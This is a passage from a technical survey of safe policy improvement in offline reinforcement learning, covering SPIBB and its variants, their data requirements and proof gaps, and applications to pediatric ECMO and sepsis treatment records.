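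SPIBB's average was close to the best. Its worst 1% also stayed at or above the baseline, except when thresholds were low and only ten runs were recorded, where it fell slightly short. With N∧ = 20, it was safe throughout and nearly optimal on large datasets. The looser variant has no guarantee but did better on both measures.

When a uniformly random policy collected the data, SPIBB still outperformed the other methods, although the proof requires data from the baseline. However, thresholds of 10 or less were not completely safe with 20 or fewer runs. The looser variant also lost its advantage, which had come from shifting probability towards actions that the baseline took often. That shift had helped because the baseline tended to choose better-than-average actions.

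The results also depend on the quality of the baseline. In randomly generated environments with a poor baseline, almost any change is an improvement, so SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. With a baseline close to the optimum, SPIBB and its variant were the only methods that Laroche and colleagues judged safe. The worst 1% of runs with these two methods could still fall below the baseline, which the slack in the guarantee permits.

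A larger test used a simulated helicopter that had to fly to a corner of a square without exceeding a speed limit. Its position and speed vary continuously, so states hardly ever repeat and ordinary counts are useless. Laroche and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts, which weight each recorded use of an action between 0 and 1 according to how close the recorded state is to the current one. They added the SPIBB rule to DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict the values of actions.

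On datasets of 10,000 moves, plain DQN earned −0.5 on average, far below the baseline, and its worst 10% of policies earned −1, the lowest possible return. Over 300 training runs per setting, the SPIBB version beat the baseline on average with any threshold of at least 1, and its worst 10% also beat the baseline with thresholds of at least 8. However, the proof does not cover neural networks or pseudo-counts. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also says that such extensions lose the guarantee.

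Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note in *Deep SPI* that most guarantees of safe improvement still concern offline learning with a finite table of states. In their theory for neural networks that learn by acting, keeping each update close to the current policy ensures steady improvement. Their algorithm matched or beat PPO and other strong methods on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

### A budget instead of a threshold

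A fixed threshold treats an action with nine observations very differently from one with ten. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget. If u(s, a) is again a measure of uncertainty, their Soft-SPIBB algorithm requires in every state that

Σₐ u(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ B

B is the budget (written ε in the paper). Every change in an action's probability uses some of it, and changes to uncertain actions use more. SPIBB is the special case in which any change to an under-observed action would use an infinite amount of the budget.

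In the four-action example, let u be 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action was tried. Moving a probability of 0.1 from the first action to the fourth uses 0.1 × (0.500 + 0.354), or about 0.085, of the budget. Moving the same amount from the second to the third uses about 0.054, because both of those actions have more data. The first change raises the state's estimated value by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, so the first may be the better use of the budget despite being more uncertain, although SPIBB would rule it out.

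Nadjahi and colleagues give an exact algorithm, which solves a linear program in each state, and a faster approximate one. The approximate version moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of uncertainty until the budget runs out. In random environments with a strong baseline, it beat SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of cases. It was slightly unsafe only with the strongest baseline and fewer than 20 recorded runs.

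### The flaw in the soft variant's proof

Nadjahi and colleagues' proof that Soft-SPIBB is safe assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast along a trajectory. On average, the next state-action pair the baseline reaches must be at most κ times as uncertain as the current one, where κ is less than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, κ must be below about 1.05.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) show in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that very simple environments break this assumption. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to either of two final states with equal probability. If the dataset contains 100 visits to the first state, each final state has about 50. With uncertainty u = 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, uncertainty rises from 0.100 in the first state to about 0.141 in the final states, a factor of 1.41. If the visits split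 unevenly, the average uncertainty of the final states is higher still. With m equally likely final states, the factor is at least √m, so for any discount factor γ there is an environment that violates the assumption. Two final states are enough whenever γ is above 0.707.

When the discount factor was above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues also found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption at every state-action pair in the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. Soft-SPIBB did perform well in tests, but no theorem supports those results.

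A second theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues doesn't need this assumption. It instead requires the new policy to favour actions with higher estimated values under the baseline, which their algorithms ensure only if they stop after one update. Its proof also misapplied Hoeffding's inequality to values computed from the estimated model.

Scholl and colleagues repair it by replacing these values with recorded averages. Let Q̂(s, a) be the average discounted return that the baseline went on to earn after taking action a in state s. Hoeffding's inequality does apply to this average if the returns are independent, for example because each comes from a different run. The corrected algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and adds the condition

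Σₐ Q̂(s, a) · π(a | s) ≥ Σₐ Q̂(s, a) · π_b(a | s)

In every state, the new policy must therefore choose actions that look at least as good, on average, as the baseline's. The proof has four steps.

1. Let Q_b(s, a) be the real value of taking action a in state s and then following the baseline. The difference in value between the two policies is the discounted sum, over the states that the new policy visits, of Σₐ Q_b(s, a) · [π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)].
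2. Split Q_b into the recorded average Q̂ and an error. The added condition ensures that the part with Q̂ is never negative.
3. If no return is larger in size than G_max, and u(s, a) is √(2 ln(2 · |S| · |A|/δ)/n), all the errors are at most u(s, a) · G_max with probability at least 1 − δ. The budget then limits the loss at each step to B · G_max.
4. The discounted weights of all steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most ζ = B · G_max/(1 − γ).

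With γ = 0.95 and G_max = 1, a budget of 0.01 gives a slack of 0.2. Unlike SPIBB's slack, this slack depends only on quantities the operator knows before seeing the data. With more data, each change uses less of the budget, so the same budget permits larger departures from the baseline.

Scholl and colleagues also propose a heuristic version, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. They compared the algorithms in 10,000 trials on random environments and on Wet Chicken, a benchmark in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. On both benchmarks, the heuristic version performed best of all the SPIBB algorithms, both on average and in the worst 1% of trials. The provably safe version did almost as well as the original Soft-SPIBB.

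Methods that penalised uncertain actions tended to have higher averages, while methods that restricted the policy did better in the worst 1%, especially with little data. An operator who can deploy only one policy has good reason to prefer the second group. But the soft algorithms did best with δ = 1, which provides no confidence, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well they perform when their guarantees are meaningful.

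### When nobody knows the baseline

All these methods need the baseline's action probabilities, which are often unavailable when people made the decisions, as in medicine. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from the data. If the baseline took an action in four of the 40 recorded visits to a state, that action's estimated probability there is 0.1. In states absent from the data, every action gets the same probability.

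Their theorem keeps the original guarantee but adds to the slack

( 2R_max/(1 − γ) ) · √( (3 · |S| · |A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N )

R_max is the largest absolute reward, N is the number of recorded runs, and the total confidence error becomes δ + 2δ′. Raising N∧ does not reduce this extra term. Simão and colleagues explain that it cannot, because otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a guarantee relative to that policy. The term depends on the number of runs because moves within a run are not independent.

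The extra slack can be very large. With 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, it is about 15.7 after 2,000 runs, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 49 million runs. The proof also treats the estimated baseline as if it had collected the data, because it fits the data at least as well as the true baseline does. This step is not fully rigorous, since the estimate depends on the same data.

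Estimated baselines work much better in practice than the theorem suggests. In random environments, Soft-SPIBB even did slightly better with an estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimate make good actions more likely in some states and less likely in others, and that the algorithm can exploit the states where they are more likely and avoid the others.

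They also returned to the helicopter, training policies on 1,000 datasets of 10,000 moves each. For the estimated baseline in the table, they trained a neural network to predict the recorded actions. On its own, this imitation earned an average of only 1.88.

| Method | Baseline supplied | Average return | Return exceeded by 99% of policies | Policies better than the true baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
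| True baseline | – | 2.27 | 2.18 | – |
| SPIBB | True | 3.34 | 2.39 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | Estimated | 2.97 | 2.15 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB | True | 3.54 | 2.82 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Estimated | 3.30 | 2.47 | 99.6% |
| Uncertainty penalty | None | 3.16 | 0.23 | 87.6% |
| Double DQN, no safeguard | None | 0.25 | −1.00 | 7.6% |

The uncertainty penalty had a higher average than SPIBB with an estimated baseline, but its bad policies were far worse. With only 3,000 moves per dataset, its policies beat the true baseline in 0.6% of cases. With the estimated baseline, SPIBB's did so in 58.2% of cases and Soft-SPIBB's in 76.0%. An operator with so little data and no record of the original policy would still have a substantial chance of getting a worse one with any of these methods.

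## How much data the improvement guarantee needs

Solving the SPIBB theorem for the count threshold shows how many observations a chosen slack requires. The estimated gain drops out of the calculation, because the operator learns it only after running the algorithm. The threshold is then

N∧ = 32 · V_max² · L / ( ζ² · (1 − γ)² ), where L = ln( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ )

Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a grid with 25 states and 4 actions. In an environment of that size, with γ = 0.95 and all values between −1 and 1, if the operator wants a slack of 0.1 with δ = 0.05, L is about 25.6 and the threshold is 32.8 million observations for each state-action pair.

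A newer version of the theorem replaces L with ln(8 · |S|² · |A|²/δ), or about 14.3, which lowers the threshold to 18.3 million. Engelen and colleagues quote this version but print ζ without the square, which would give only 1.8 million. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), who derived the formula in *More for Less*, square ζ. The square is correct because the number of observations should not depend on the units of reward. Counting rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies both V_max and ζ by 100, and since V_max is squared, these factors cancel only if ζ is squared too.

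A robot making one move per second would need 212 days to collect 18.3 million observations of a single pair, and 58 years to collect them for all 100 pairs. The threshold is this high mostly because of the precision required. Halving ζ quadruples the threshold, which also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Higher confidence requires relatively little extra data, since reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the threshold by only 16%.

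### Thresholds of 3 to 7

Recent experiments set the threshold N∧ millions of times lower. Galesloot and colleagues used 3 on three benchmarks, one of which has about 118,000 states, and 7 on Wet Chicken. Simão and colleagues used 7 in random environments with 50 states, and 3 for the helicopter with 10,000 recorded moves.

In the 25-state example, a threshold of 7 gives a slack of about 216 under the original theorem and about 76 under the tightest version available. No policy can be worse than another by more than 2 when all values lie between −1 and 1, so neither guarantee rules out any possible loss. Even the tightest version needs about 33,000 observations per state-action pair before the slack falls below 2.

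The rule is still sensible at such low thresholds, because it stops the algorithm from changing the baseline after one or two lucky outcomes. But the evidence that it works at these thresholds comes from experiments in the environments researchers have tested, and it doesn't provide values of ζ and δ for a new environment.

Scholl and colleagues checked what happens when the settings do give a meaningful bound. They used a version of Wet Chicken with 25 states, where the baseline earns 29.5 and the best policy 43.1, and accepted a slack of 8. They calculated that SPIBB would need 1,832,114 observations per pair, and left it out of the test. (That number matches δ = 0.95. For the δ = 0.05 that they state, the formula gives about 2.07 million.)

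Their provably safe algorithm, the corrected version of Soft-SPIBB, guaranteed a return of at least 21.5. With a million recorded moves, the worst 1% of its policies averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper inequality that accounts for the variance in the data. The bound held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests it is looser than necessary. A competing method called DUIPI, which penalises uncertain actions, reached 38.0 with a bound of 37.6. However, that bound assumes normally distributed action values and uses an approximate variance. With 50,000 moves or fewer, DUIPI did little more than repeat the baseline's preferred actions.

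### Two outcomes at a time

The original threshold grows almost in proportion to the number of states. To bound the total error in an action's estimated transition probabilities, the proof must cover all 2^|S| possible sets of next states. Wienhöft and colleagues avoid this by splitting each transition into a series of steps with two possible outcomes each.

Suppose an action leads to states A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The proof splits this transition into two steps. The first leads to A with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the second leads to B with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 or to C with probability 0.4. The probability of reaching C is still 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The intermediate step earns no reward and adds no discounting, so every policy keeps its value. The proof now needs only 2² sets per step instead of 2^|S|, although it has to cover more steps. The split adds no information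 to the data, and SPIBB itself runs as before because the split is used only in the proof.

Splitting also allows a more exact calculation. When a step has two outcomes, the number of times each occurs follows a binomial distribution. Wienhöft and colleagues compute the width of the interval from this distribution instead of from a general inequality that overestimates it. They assume that all values of the unknown probability are equally likely before seeing any data. A computer can find the resulting threshold by trying different values, since no closed formula gives it.

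For the settings above, the formulas require the following numbers of observations per pair:

| States | Original theorem | Two outcomes | Two outcomes, binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.8 million | 18.3 million | 13.3 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 21.8 million | 16.7 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 27.7 million | 22.5 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues report that splitting alone reduces the threshold by a factor of 10 at around 100 states, but their formulas give a factor of about 5. The reduction is much larger in bigger environments. They acknowledge that the thresholds remain infeasible in practice.

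They therefore tested the improvement indirectly. They chose a practical threshold for SPIBB, calculated the slack it implied, and found the lower thresholds that gave the same slack under the new theorems. They then ran SPIBB with each threshold 1,000 times per dataset size on the 5×5 grid, Wet Chicken and a 376-state resource-gathering task. With the binomial threshold, policies on the grid began to beat the baseline with about half as much data. The operator can therefore lower the threshold without weakening the guarantee, although the guarantee was already too weak to be useful.

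### Pooling data and removing actions

Engelen and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by using what the operator already knows about the environment. For example, if ice is equally slippery everywhere, a move right has the same chance of sliding whichever square it starts from. The operator can tell the algorithm that these chances are equal without knowing what they are. The algorithm then pools the observations and compares the total with N∧. If all 100 pairs in the 25-state example had the same probabilities, 18.3 million moves in total would be enough, instead of 1.8 billion.

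Their second technique removes actions that no optimal policy would take. It needs no data, but the operator has to know the rewards and which transitions are possible. The algorithm calculates each state's value assuming that every transition has the worst possible outcome, and again assuming the best. If one action guarantees a return of at least 5 and another can never return more than 4, the second cannot be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the algorithm removes it.

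A more exact check uses a program to determine whether the equations for the unknown probabilities have a solution. It can remove actions that the simpler comparison misses, but it is far too slow. On the grid, one program took six hours to determine that a single state-action pair could not be removed, and another had not finished after 12 hours.

The researchers tested pooling and the simpler form of removal on five benchmarks, with 1,024 repetitions and a threshold of 200:

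| Benchmark | Pooling | Removing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Over 100 times less data | No effect |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 20 rounds | Over 100 times less data | No effect |
| Resource gathering | Less data | No effect |
| Pac-Man | No shared probabilities | Up to about 100 times less data |
| Taxi | Less data | Up to about 100 times less data |

Taxi was the only benchmark where both techniques helped, and combining them worked best.

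Pooling also made some bad runs worse, because one misleading estimate affected many pairs. In Taxi, resource gathering and rock-paper-scissors, some policies fell below the baseline, and the losses were larger with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors reduced the problem. Engelen and colleagues note that every loss stayed within the permitted slack. With δ = 0.05, however, that slack was about 2,895 in Taxi, and 41 in rock-paper-scissors at the lower threshold.

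### Changing only a few decisions

Another way to save data is to change the baseline in far fewer states. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) defines decision points as states where at least one action has N∧ or more observations and a recorded average return at least as high as the state's overall average. In all other states, the algorithm returns "defer" and leaves the choice to whoever was already making it. When planning, it treats everything that happens between two decision points as one long move.

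With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

( V_max/(1 − γ) ) · √( ln(C/δ) / N∧ )

C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ observations. In the 25-state example C is at most 100, so a slack of 0.1 requires about 304,000 observations per pair, a sixtieth of the 18.3 million above. If only ten pairs have that many observations, the requirement falls only a little, to about 212,000, because C is inside a logarithm. Most of the saving comes from comparing recorded returns directly instead of bounding the errors of an entire estimated model.

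The decision-point method does not need the baseline's action probabilities for training. On a 10×10 grid, Sharma and colleagues generated data from a "careless" expert that acted perfectly except in a few states, where it chose the worst action 90% of the time. When SPIBB had to estimate this expert's policy, its worst results got worse, and the decision-point method did better.

For continuous states, the algorithm counts recorded states within a chosen distance of the current one, and the bound includes an extra term for the differences between neighbouring states. Sharma and colleagues applied this version, with N∧ = 50, to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It followed the clinicians' policy more than 95% of the time and was the only method whose estimated value exceeded theirs. A doctor could review so few proposed changes much more easily than an entirely new policy.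 However, 50 observations are again too few for the theorem to give a useful slack.

### A study of children on ECMO

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) supports patients with heart or lung failure by adding oxygen to their blood outside the body. Clinicians have to adjust the machine constantly, but testing new strategies on critically ill children would be unethical. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) therefore adapted the SPIBB rule to more than 6,000 hours of records from 78 children.

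For each hour, the algorithm decides whether to raise, lower or maintain each of four controls: the ECMO blood flow, the ECMO oxygen flow, and the oxygen concentrations in the ECMO circuit and the ventilator. It learns a separate policy for each control. The reward measures how far the child's vital signs and laboratory values move towards ranges chosen by physicians, with bonuses and penalties of 5 to 10 points for changes in a neurological injury score.

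A child's exact readings rarely recur, so the researchers sorted the recorded hours into 100 groups with similar readings. They used these groups to count actions and to estimate the clinicians' policy, while a separate model predicted action values from the full readings. The algorithm could depart from the clinicians' estimated policy only for actions with at least 5, 10 or 15 observations in a group. Each training set contained about two thirds of the children, which gave an average of roughly 14 observations for each action in each group. The counts were very uneven because clinicians usually left the controls unchanged.

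The researchers could not try the policies on patients, so they estimated each policy's value from the records of children left out of training. They also measured disagreement, the share of hours in which a policy's preferred action differed from the clinicians'.

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | −0.18 | 68% |
| Threshold of 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Threshold of 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
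| Threshold of 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |

The threshold controls how far the policies depart from clinical practice, but it does not give them a SPIBB guarantee. Raising it alone would not give them one either.

The theorem assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose clinicians increase the oxygen flow mainly for children who look unwell in ways the records do not capture. Increases will then tend to precede bad outcomes, and the algorithm may wrongly estimate that they cause harm. More records of the same kind would only increase the confidence assigned to that estimate. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues acknowledge this risk of unmeasured confounding.

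Grouping hides further differences, since two children in the same group may respond differently to the same change. Delgrange and colleagues note that standard methods for safe improvement take the states as given and do not consider learned representations. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) addresses hidden state with policies that have limited memory. Memory can help if earlier readings contain information that the current ones lack, but it also leaves less data for each case. Remembering just the previous hour's group would turn 100 groups into 10,000 combinations, with less than one recorded hour for each on average.

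The clinicians' policy is itself an estimate. To account for this, Simão and colleagues' theorem adds extra slack that depends on the number of recorded runs, here the number of children. With 100 groups, three actions, the study's discount factor of 0.99 and δ′ = 0.025, the extra slack is about 484 times the largest possible reward, although two policies can differ by at most 200 times that reward. Reducing the extra slack to a tenth of this range would require records from about 46,000 children. An international registry recorded only 2,394 paediatric ECMO runs in 2021.

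Learning the four controls separately creates another problem, because the data for each control reflect how clinicians set the other three, but the new policies would change all four at once. Raising the oxygen flow could then have a different effect than it did in the records, even if the estimate was accurate under the clinicians' settings.

The theorem also requires transition probabilities that stay the same over time, but in hospitals they may change as equipment and treatments do. If the chance of sliding on the icy grid rises steadily from 5% to 15% while the robot collects a million observations, the estimate will be about 10% with a 95% margin of only 0.14 percentage points, so the interval will exclude the current value of 15%. Yash Chandak and colleagues (2020) have extended safe policy improvement to changing environments.

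The estimated values in the table do not fill these gaps, because they come from a model fitted to the same kind of records and have no lower confidence bound like the one in a high-confidence test. The policy without a threshold has the best estimate, but it disagrees with the clinicians in 68% of hours, so its estimate depends heavily on actions with little data. Record length also depended on the outcome, because the researchers kept only the first 48 hours for children whose neurological scores stayed normal but continued to the final assessment for those with persistent or worsening injury. They say that neither the estimated values nor agreement with past practice establishes clinical safety, and they call for prospective validation at several hospitals before any clinical use.

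## Adding a safe-set guarantee to baseline improvement

A policy can improve on the baseline's return by taking more risks. On the icy grid without discounting, always crossing the ice gives twice the average return of crossing in half of the runs, but it also doubles the share of runs that end in the hole, from 5% to 10%.

Staying close to the baseline doesn't help if the baseline is too dangerous. Suppose the data came from the policy that always crosses, and the operator allows falls in only 5% of runs. The best permitted policy then earns half as much as the baseline, so no policy can satisfy both guarantees unless the operator accepts a very large slack or compares the new policy with a safer baseline.

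### No loss on any objective

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, give safety a reward of its own. Let J_k(π) be the value of policy π under the k-th reward. For a dataset D, they require

Pr( J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) > −ζ for every k | D ) > 1 − δ

Among the policies that meet this condition, the algorithm looks for the one with the highest weighted sum of values, using weights the operator chooses. A guarantee on the weighted sum alone would be weaker because, with equal weights, a policy that gains 10 on the task and loses 4 on safety would pass.

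The algorithm keeps Soft-SPIBB's budget B for departures from the baseline. It also adds one condition for each reward in every state:

Σₐ π(a | s) · [ Q̂_k(s, a) − V̂_k(s) ] ≥ 0

Q̂_k and V̂_k are the baseline's action values and state values for reward k in the estimated model. No objective then gets worse in any state, according to the estimates. The stated slack is B · V_max/(1 − γ) for each objective, and extra objectives require little more data. However, the proof has a gap because it relies on the Soft-SPIBB theorem in which Scholl and colleagues later found a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality.

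Satija and colleagues tested their method on 100 random 10×10 grids with pits, using one reward for reaching the goal quickly and another for staying out of the pits. They set δ to 0.1 and counted a failure whenever a policy did worse than the baseline on either reward. Maximising a weighted sum of the two rewards often failed, regardless of dataset size. Their method kept the failure rate below 10%, as did a version that applies a high-confidence test to each objective. A looser budget led to more failures.

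Like the Seldonian constraint in the diabetes test, this guarantee is relative to the baseline, so if the baseline is unsafe, the new policy can be equally unsafe. Satija and colleagues note that the method can also enforce a fixed limit if the estimated improvement is large enough to allow for error. Otherwise, the method returns no solution.

### Treatments for sepsis

They also applied the method to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using the intensive-care records of 20,954 patients. They sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states. Each treatment combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The main reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. A second reward subtracted 10 for every treatment that clinicians had given fewer than ten times in the patient's current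 state in the training data.

The table gives average estimates on test patients over ten random splits of the data. A lower rare-treatment score means fewer unusual treatments.

| Policy | Objective | Survival return | Rare-treatment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum | Survival only | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| No loss allowed | Survival only | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Weighted sum | Both, equally | 87.17 | 2.41 |
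| No loss allowed | Both, equally | 86.77 | 2.53 |

Maximising survival alone doubled the use of rare treatments. Its estimated return of 97.68 would mean that almost every patient survived, which is hard to believe, and the estimate depends heavily on treatments with few examples. The no-loss conditions prevented the increase in rare treatments but also removed nearly all of the estimated gain. With equal weights, even the plain weighted sum improved on both objectives, but Satija and colleagues say that such weights are generally hard to find.

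The policies also differed in how aggressively they treated patients. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors. The survival-only policy recommended them in 562 of those states, with large doses in 295. The no-loss policy with equal weights recommended them in 93, with large doses in 47.

The second reward, like an uncertainty penalty, discourages unfamiliar treatments rather than dangerous ones, so the experiment does not test a safe-set guarantee. Satija and colleagues also warn that their estimates do not show that the policies are ready for use in intensive care.

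### A shield built from recorded data

Galesloot and colleagues set a fixed limit on risk instead of comparing it with the baseline policy's risk. Their algorithm, shielded SPIBB, computes a shield from the dataset and then improves the policy using only the actions the shield permits. The operator must label the unsafe and target states and specify which transitions are possible. The algorithm then estimates their probabilities.

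It first builds an interval model, which gives each possible transition a range of probabilities:

[ max(ξ, T̂ − c), min(1, T̂ + c) ]

T̂ is the estimated probability, and c is the Hoeffding margin, with the total confidence error δ divided among all possible transitions. The tiny positive number ξ keeps the probability of every possible transition above zero. Together, the intervals form an admissible set of models. Its confidence is only approximately 1 − δ, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to the raw frequency and T̂ is a smoothed estimate.

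Data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. After 100 moves without a fall, the probability of falling could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. Without being given the possible transitions, the algorithm would have to allow for a sudden fall from every square.

The next step is to compute worst-case reach-avoid probabilities. A reach-avoid probability is the probability of arriving at a target state without first entering an unsafe one. Let V(s) be 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe states. In every other state,

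V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = min over T in the intervals of Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The maximum chooses the best action, and the minimum chooses the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes:

| Next state | Reach-avoid probability from there | Interval | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary state | 0.6 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.20 |
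| Unsafe state | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.20 |

To find the worst case, the algorithm can start by giving each outcome the lowest probability in its interval, for a total of 0.65. It then adds the remaining 0.35 to the worst outcomes first, up to the top of their intervals. This gives Q(s, a) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72.

The shield permits an action if Q(s, a) is greater than 1 − θ, where θ is the highest acceptable risk for an action. With θ = 0.2, it would block the action in the table. The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted action has a real reach-avoid probability of at least 1 − θ if the best possible actions follow it. This holds because an action that passes in the worst case passes in every admissible model.

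### When no action passes

The theorem assumes that every state has at least one permissible action, but this can easily fail, as the icy grid shows. If 90 of 100 recorded moves to the right from the upper middle square succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success probability has a lower bound of 0.764. The robot can reach the goal from the start or the upper left square only by passing through the upper middle square, so the worst-case reach-avoid probability is at most 0.764 in all three squares. With θ = 0.2, none of them has a permissible action, although the real risk of crossing is only 10%. A real shield would have even wider intervals, because it has to divide δ among all the transitions.

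For such states, Galesloot and colleagues use a relaxed rule. The shield permits every action whose worst-case probability is within a margin κ of the highest. In the upper middle square, moving right scores 0.764. Moving up or left also risks a slide into the hole, and the robot would still have to cross afterwards. If the data for those moves are similar, each scores about 0.764 × 0.764 = 0.584. With κ = 0.05, the shield therefore permits only moving right, which is sensible but not covered by the theorem.

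The relaxed rule probably matters most with small datasets. An 8×8 grid with four actions and three possible outcomes per action has about 750 possible transitions. With δ = 0.1, reducing the margin c to 0.1 takes about 480 observations of each state-action pair.

### Shielding the baseline and the improvement step

Galesloot and colleagues shield the baseline first so that SPIBB doesn't copy its dangerous actions. They remove every blocked action and divide its probability equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then updates the policy as before, except that it copies the shielded baseline and treats blocked actions as under-observed, however often they occur in the dataset. The probability of blocked actions therefore stays at 0.

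In the four-action example used earlier for SPIBB, suppose the shield blocks the third action, which has a baseline probability of 0.3. The probability of each of the other three actions then rises by 0.1.

| Action | Recorded tries | Estimated value | Baseline | Plain SPIBB | Shielded baseline | Shielded SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 16 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
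| Third (blocked) | 12 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With a count threshold of 10, the second action is the only permitted action that is well observed, so the algorithm cannot improve on the shielded baseline. If the action values stay the same, the new policy's estimated value in this state is 2.4, compared with 2.6 for the original baseline and 3.0 for plain SPIBB. This is consistent with the improvement guarantee, because shielded SPIBB is designed to improve only on the shielded baseline.

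Galesloot and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best policy in the estimated model among those that copy the shielded baseline where required. To extend this result to the real environment, they rely on the theory of SPIBB, which assumes that the baseline collected the data. But the original baseline collected the data, not the shielded one, so the errors that cancel in SPIBB's proof may not cancel here. In the table, the shielded baseline takes the first action twice as often as the original did, although the dataset contains only four examples of that action.

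### Four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield with SPIBB and with DUIPI, which penalises uncertain actions. They used random environments with traps, the Wet Chicken river, an 8×8 grid called Frozen Lake, and a simplified Pac-Man maze with two randomly moving ghosts. They set θ to 0.01 for Pac-Man and 0.2 for the others. For each dataset size, they ran every method 1,000 times and reported the average return over all runs and over the worst ten.

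With small datasets, the shielded methods generally beat the unshielded ones on both measures, and the gain was usually larger in the worst 1% of runs. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With plenty of data, the shielded and unshielded methods tended to reach similar returns.

On Frozen Lake, the safety requirement was to reach the goal without falling into a hole. None of the policies learned from small datasets met it, because they never reached the goal, with or without shielding. The shielded policies did avoid the holes, while some of the unshielded policies' actions risked a fall, so the shielded policies were still the better choice for an operator who cared only about avoiding holes.

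In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline got worse as the dataset grew. More data narrows the intervals, so more actions pass the same threshold θ, including some that the shield had correctly blocked. The researchers had chosen thresholds that worked well with small datasets.

The researchers judged safety from the return, so these results give little information about how often the policies violated the safety requirement. In all four benchmarks, unsafe states have a negative reward and all other states have a reward of zero or more, so a negative average return shows that some runs were unsafe. But the average can be positive even when many runs are unsafe. For example, if reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and falling gave a reward of −1, a policy that fell in 40% of runs and reached the goal in the rest would average 0.2.

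### A permitted action that always ends in failure

The shield's guarantee has a more basic limit, which remains even when the transition probabilities are known exactly. For example, a state may have two actions. The risky action enters an unsafe state with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the same state. The safe action always reaches the target.

Since the safe action is always available, V(s) is 1. The risky action has Q(s, a) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. With θ = 0.2, an action needs a Q-value above 0.8, so the shield permits the risky action. A policy that takes it once and then takes the safe action fails in 10% of runs. The failure rate is 19% with two risky attempts and 27% with three. A policy that always takes the risky action eventually fails with probability 1, although the shield permits every step.

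Maximising return can lead to this policy. Suppose each risky attempt earns 0.2, reaching the target earns 1, and γ is 0.95. Taking the safe action at once is worth 1, while repeating the risky action until it fails is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 1.38. An algorithm that improves return within the shield will therefore repeat the risky action.

The theorem remains true because it bounds an action's risk assuming that the best later actions follow. It doesn't require the policy to choose those actions. Galesloot and colleagues state that their shield ignores past risk, which makes it easier to compute. They call a policy "θ-safe" if it takes only permitted actions, so a θ-safe policy can still leave the safe set in every run. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of shield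 for learning by interaction and also warn that a policy may reach states where the guarantee no longer holds.

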